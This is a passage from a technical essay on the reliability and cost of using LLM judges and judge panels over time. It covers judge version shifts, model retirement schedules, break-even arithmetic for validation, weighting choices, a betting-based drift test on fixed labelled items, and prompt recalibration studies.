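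*AutoRefine* (2026) describes a model that reviews a coding agent's changes. Its developers tuned it on an earlier version of the agent's workflow, then retuned it on 125 labelled changes from the newer one. The paper reports that the retuned model recognized more of the good changes but did worse on changes from the old workflow.

### Newer evaluators are not simply stricter

A new version of a judge can be more lenient than the old one, though developers often expect it to be harsher. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared older and newer versions of three open models on the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on 48 proposals chosen for the test, but the difference was small and uncertain on the rest. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals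 the same score, which made its scores almost useless. Its comments were still specific to each proposal, and its lists of defects still separated good proposals from flawed ones. On code reviews, its scores still separated good work from bad.

These changes call for different responses. If a new version of an evaluator scores everything a little higher, the developer can adjust the threshold. If it ranks the outputs differently, adjusting the old scores won't reproduce the new ranking, so the developer has to rescore the old outputs or keep the old version. If it gives almost everything the same score, the developer shouldn't use it for that task.

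The average score doesn't show which of these has happened. When Zhang and Yang selected the top 30% of proposals, changing the version replaced 37–59% of the selection. Some of that was noise, since two runs of the same version also select different proposals, but the version change added 12 to 35 percentage points beyond that noise.

Zhang and Yang suggest identifying the kind of change with an audit of about 200 calls on proposals of known quality. They set the audit's thresholds after seeing much of the data from the three pairs, then tried it on a switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. It correctly identified the new model as stricter and in need of recalibration. But it gave lower estimates than a larger set did, both for the size of the shift (0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.73) and for the share of proposals that crossed the pass mark (12.5%, compared with 33%). Recalibration reduced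 the 33% to 19%. A small audit can therefore identify the repair needed without showing whether the repaired evaluator is good enough.

Newer versions aren't reliably more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared successive releases of MiniMax's models on several datasets and found no significant difference in nine tests, where the largest difference was 2.2 points. It also found that errors on repeated calls correlated at 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models on the same benchmark. A developer who switches from one family to the other therefore can't reuse the old estimate of how much repeated calls help.

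### How often providers retire models

A developer who uses a provider's model can't keep the same version indefinitely. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eight models retired on six dates in 2026. Going by the dates in their names, six lasted 12 to 16 months and the other two about two years. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months' for specialized variants, but says preview models may get as little as two weeks. It announced GPT-4o's January 2027 shutdown only three months ahead. GPT-5 will shut down on December 11, 2026, 16 months after its release. In late 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed February 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one year after its release.

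Two of the nine judges in Kohli's panel are affected: Claude Sonnet 4.5 retired on November 30, 2026, and GPT-4o will follow in January. Researchers can reanalyse the panel's stored verdicts but can't collect new ones from the same nine judges. GPT-5.4 nano, used in two of the tests of repeated calls, shuts down in April 2027.

Providers also remove settings and tools. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from its API version of October 2026, so developers using that version can no longer set it to zero. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard and the associated graders to shut down on November 30, 2026. Developers who run open-weight models on their own machines avoid these forced changes, although the system they check may still change.

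Developers must replace a model by the time it retires, but they can switch sooner. A team that always moved to Anthropic's newest Opus model would have switched five times between February and September 2026, assuming the company sets each model's earliest retirement date one year after release.

### The fixed cost of each configuration

Suppose validating a configuration costs $F$, and the panel then saves $g$ per output compared with a single evaluator, after paying for its extra calls. If the developer checks $N$ outputs before the next change, the panel pays for itself when

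$$N g > F, \quad \text{or} \quad N > \frac{F}{g}.$$

Buying 400 labels at $2 each costs $800. At a net gain of 5 cents per output, the total gain exceeds that cost only if the panel checks more than 16,000 outputs ($800 / $0.05) before the configuration changes. Checking 16,000 outputs takes 16 days at 1,000 a day and more than five months at 100 a day.

The cost is much lower when only an evaluator changes and the old labels still apply. Running the new version on 400 stored outputs at 1.2 cents a call costs $4.80, so the break-even point is 96 outputs. Staff time will usually cost more. Four hours at $100 an hour would raise the break-even point to about 8,100 outputs.

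Only costs that the panel adds belong in $F$. A new version of the checked system would require labels even with a single evaluator, and the panel can use the same labels. Checking that the panel is still better than the single evaluator is a separate expense. In the earlier example of a test for a 2-point gain, the developer needed labels for 195 disagreements, which would cost $390 at $2 each.

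The formula also assumes that the developer would never use an untested panel. This may be too strict when errors do little harm. Suppose a change has a 10% chance of turning the 5-cent gain into a 5-cent loss. If a test reveals the loss, the developer can switch the panel off, so testing saves half a cent per output on average. An $800 test is worth buying only if more than 160,000 outputs follow. With fewer outputs, the developer would do better to keep using the panel and run a smaller test. If a missed error could do serious harm, a 10% chance that the panel has stopped working may be unacceptable at any volume.

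### Larger panels change more often but move less

If each of nine evaluators changes twice a year, the panel changes 18 times a year, or about once every 20 days. If the developer replaces models only when they retire after 12 to 16 months, the panel changes every six to eight weeks. Providers often retire several models on the same day, which makes changes less frequent but larger.

If every change required the full $800 validation, the panel with 18 changes would need to check 288,000 outputs a year to break even. A panel in which only one evaluator changed, twice a year, would need to check 32,000. This difference would matter much less with reusable labels, because most of the 18 validations would require only new calls and some staff time.

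Each replacement also has a smaller effect in a large panel. If nine evaluators have equal weights and a new version of one scores 0.9 points higher, the panel's mean rises by only 0.1. But over a year, all nine members change. If they all became more lenient by the same amount, the panel's mean would move as far as a single evaluator's. If their shifts were independent and averaged zero, the panel's mean would typically move a third as far as a single evaluator's. If the shifts had a correlation of 0.4, the formula used for effective votes gives about 70% as far.

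Zhang and Yang's results suggest that the shifts from replacing evaluators partly cancel out. They measured five replacements on the same 48 proposals: the three open models, GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and DeepSeek's smaller model to its larger one. Three of the new models were more lenient and two were stricter, and the shifts averaged 0.43 standard deviations in size. Making all five replacements at once in a panel would have moved its scores only about 0.13 standard deviations towards leniency, if the members' scores had similar spreads. Five cases are too few to show that shifts usually cancel.

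A majority vote limits the effect of one changed evaluator, but a rule that rejects an output on any objection offers much less protection. Suppose nine evaluators each wrongly object to 2% of good outputs, independently of each other. Under the any-objection rule, the panel rejects 16.6% of good outputs. If a new version of one evaluator wrongly objects to 10%, the panel rejects 23.4%, an increase of 6.8 percentage points from an 8-point change in one member.

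### When equal weights beat tuned ones

Tuned weights are best for the configuration the developer measured, but they can do harm after a change. Suppose two evaluators give unbiased scores with independent errors, whose variances are 1 and 2. The best weights are two thirds and one third, which give the combined score an error variance of 0.67, compared with 0.75 for equal weights.

If new versions reverse the two evaluators' roles, the tuned weights give an error variance of 1.00, while equal weights still give 0.75. Compared with equal weights, the tuned weights lower the variance by 0.08 if nothing changes and raise it by 0.25 if the roles reverse, so they are the better choice only if the chance of a reversal is below 25%.

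Equal weights are therefore safer when the evaluators are about equally good and change faster than the developer can collect labels. They are often nearly as accurate, too. Weighting Kohli's nine judges by accuracy hardly improved on their majority vote. With 400 labels, an estimated accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so small differences in weight would mostly reflect chance.

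When evaluators differ greatly in ability, following the best one can be better than an equal vote, even after it gets worse. In the earlier panel with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, a new version of the strong evaluator could fall to 69% accuracy before an equal vote became better than following it alone. A sensible compromise is to drop evaluators that are clearly worse and give the rest equal weights.

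### The system or the judge

When an AI product's scores start to fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) describes a way to tell which, using a fixed set of items that people have already scored. While the judge evaluates new outputs, it also rescores one of the fixed items at regular intervals. The items and their human scores never change, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge.

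It is hard to tell whether the gap has changed by more than chance would explain. A common method compares recent scores with the original average after every new observation and raises an alarm if the difference is significant at the 5% level. Each comparison can produce a false alarm, so over a long period at least one becomes likely.

Li's test stays valid however often the developer looks at it. It works like a series of bets that the judge has changed, starting with one dollar. If the bet is that the judge has become more lenient, the gambler's wealth after $n$ rescored items is

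$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_i\,(g_i - g_0)\big).$$

Here $g_i$ is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $g_0$ is the average gap at the start. The size of the bet, $\lambda_i$, can depend on earlier results but not on $g_i$, and must be small enough that the wealth never becomes negative.

If the judge hasn't changed, $g_i$ equals $g_0$ on average, so the expected wealth stays at $1. If the gambler stops on reaching $100, the expected wealth is still at most $1, so the chance of ever getting there is at most 1%. Li runs ten such bets for a judge with five criteria, one for leniency and one for strictness on each, so the chance that any of them raises a false alarm is at most 10%.

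After a real change, the wealth tends to grow. If it started at $1 and grew by 4% per rescored item, it would reach $100 after 118 items. With one fixed item rescored for every five new outputs, this would take about 590 new outputs.

### What Li's experiments found

Li tested the method on chatbot responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset and Reddit summaries from the TL;DR dataset. Each run simulated a stream of 1,200 outputs with a change after the first 300. A cheap Gemini model scored every output, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge under test, scored 30% of them. The fixed set had 200 items. A separate test raised an alarm if the system's outputs seemed to be getting worse.

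In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, and most average scores rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2, after a median of 498 outputs, and in 50 of 60 runs on TL;DR. Li's comparison with other tests gives a detection rate of 97% on HelpSteer2, so two of those 60 alarms probably came before the change. The method never attributed the change to the system, but this was partly because the system alarm responds only to falling scores and the new judge was more lenient.

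A stricter scoring prompt was a harder case because it made the system appear to get worse, and in half of the 120 runs the system really did get worse. If the system alarm came first, Li's rule was to wait for another 300 outputs to see whether the fixed items showed a change in the judge. The rule correctly identified a changed judge in 110 of the 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and in all 120 on TL;DR. With a wait of only 50 outputs, it did so in 91 of the HelpSteer2 runs.

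| Test on the fixed items, HelpSteer2 | False alarms when nothing changed | New version detected |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rolling test | 75% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley test, calibrated on unchanged streams | 8% | 8% |
| Li's test | 3% | 97% |

On TL;DR, the rolling test's false-alarm rate was 67%. In 16 of the 60 runs on HelpSteer2, it raised an alarm before anything had changed, which lowered its detection rate there.

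The method needs a fairly large set of labelled items. With 50 items and one rescoring for every 20 outputs, it detected the new version in only 4 of 60 runs. If the judge and the system change together, the rule reports only the change in the judge, so the developer has to recalibrate the judge before finding out whether the system also got worse. When only the system got worse, the monitor detected this in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR.

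Li puts the cost at about 64% of having the strong judge score every output, or 68–71% with the longer wait on HelpSteer2. These figures exclude the human labels. At Li's prices, a call to the strong judge costs about 0.16 cents, so the 36% saving is worth less than 0.06 cents per output. If labels for 200 items cost $2 each, it would take about 710,000 outputs to recover the $400. The labels are therefore worth buying to find out what changed rather than to save money on calls.

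### Fixed items for a panel

Li tested one judge at a time, but the method extends easily to a panel. A developer could track the panel's mean score on the fixed items or each member's score separately. Both options require the same labels and calls.

Watching each evaluator separately should reveal a change in one of them much sooner than watching their mean. The number of rescored items needed grows roughly in proportion to the variance of the scores and falls with the square of the shift. When one of nine evaluators shifts, the mean shifts only a ninth as much. Averaging also reduces the variance, but at a correlation of 0.4 only to 47% of a single evaluator's, so a test on the mean needs about 38 times as many items as a test on the evaluator that changed. Watching all nine separately means placing nine times as many bets, which raises the target for each from $100 to $900, but reaching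 the higher target takes only about 1.5 times as many items.

A test of average scores can still miss important changes. Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the average score on most proposals hardly moved, but 39% of the top selection changed. A new version could also start making the same mistakes as another member without its own average changing. So after every announced replacement, a developer should also recalculate error rates and error correlations on the fixed items. With 200 items, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.07, which is small enough to detect a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 but not from 0.4 to 0.45.

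The fixed items also say nothing about new kinds of input, because they never change. Detecting those requires fresh labels.

### When to recalibrate

*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) studied a judge that stays the same while its inputs change. The judge scored 500 turns from German and English shopping conversations from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared its scores with the average of three human ratings. Software periodically rewrote the judge's prompt using recent examples. After turn 214, the mix of high-scoring and low-scoring conversations changed abruptly.

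Like tuned weights, a tuned prompt can fit conditions that no longer hold. The prompts that had improved most before the shift did worst just after it. In streams that began with low-scoring conversations, one method for rewriting the scoring criteria had reduced GPT-5.4 nano's error by 58% compared with the original prompt, the best result of six methods. Just after the shift, the judge's error with this method was 12% higher than with the original prompt, the worst result of the six. It was 11% lower after the next scheduled rewrite and 25% lower by the end. With Gemma 4 as the judge, the method with the largest early improvement also did worst just after the shift.

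Kleinkop and colleagues also compared a fixed schedule with a rule that rewrote the prompt whenever the average error over recent turns exceeded a threshold. With a window of 20 turns and a threshold of 0.4 points, this rule reduced the overall error from 0.53 to 0.47 for one rewriting method and from 0.59 to 0.49 for another. The paper gives 0.55 instead of 0.59 elsewhere for what appears to be the same condition. A slower rule, with a window of 50 turns and a threshold of 0.6, did worse than the schedule for the first method.

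This doesn't establish that measured errors are a better trigger for rewriting the prompt than a fixed schedule. The average error was above 0.4 even with the best rule, so that rule probably triggered a rewrite after most windows of 20 turns. It could have rewritten the prompt up to 25 times, while the schedule allowed six rewrites. A schedule with the same number of rewrites would be a fairer comparison. Checking a short window repeatedly also makes false alarms more likely, as with the rolling test in Li's experiments, although here a false alarm only causes an unnecessary rewrite.

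The experiment also assumed that human ratings arrive immediately for every turn. Few products have such ratings, and a developer who had them would have less need for a judge. The results come from one dataset, with three samples of each kind of stream, so they support recalibrating after a shift more strongly than they support any particular trigger for recalibration.

### Fresh labels and changed standards

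*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more practical arrangement at Netflix. Language models check short texts that explain why the service recommends a film or series, with a separate judge for each of three required criteria. Every week, at least three people rate each of about 300 explanations, with extra weight on newer titles. At $2 a rating, this would cost about $1,800 a week, or less than two cents for each of the hundreds of thousands of explanations the system produces in that time.

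The judge triggers an alarm if its agreement with the majority rating falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. This allows for weeks when the explanations are hard for people too. But with only three raters, one careless rater can lower the threshold a lot. If the raters match the majority 95%, 92% and 80% of the time, the average is 89% and the standard deviation about 8 points, so the judge's agreement can fall to 73% without an alarm. No alarm occurred in the five-week experiment, which is encouraging but weak evidence that nothing had changed.

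In the weekly reviews, raters also found explanations that met every criterion but were still confusing, and comparisons between stand-up specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultures. The agreement scores didn't necessarily reveal these problems, because the judges and raters were following the same guidelines. Kong and colleagues report that when such a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines and retune the judges.

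A revision like this changes the standard itself. For a panel, it is the kind of change that takes the most work, because the developer must add the new guideline to every member's prompt and may also have to replace some of the labels needed to retest them. If the developer updates the prompts but not the labels, Li's test may indicate that the judge has drifted when it is correctly following the new rule. If the developer updates neither, the test will detect no drift while the panel applies the old rule. Relabelling only the outputs that the revision could affect reduces the work. If it concerns comedy specials and these make up 5% of 400 labelled outputs, people need to recheck 20.
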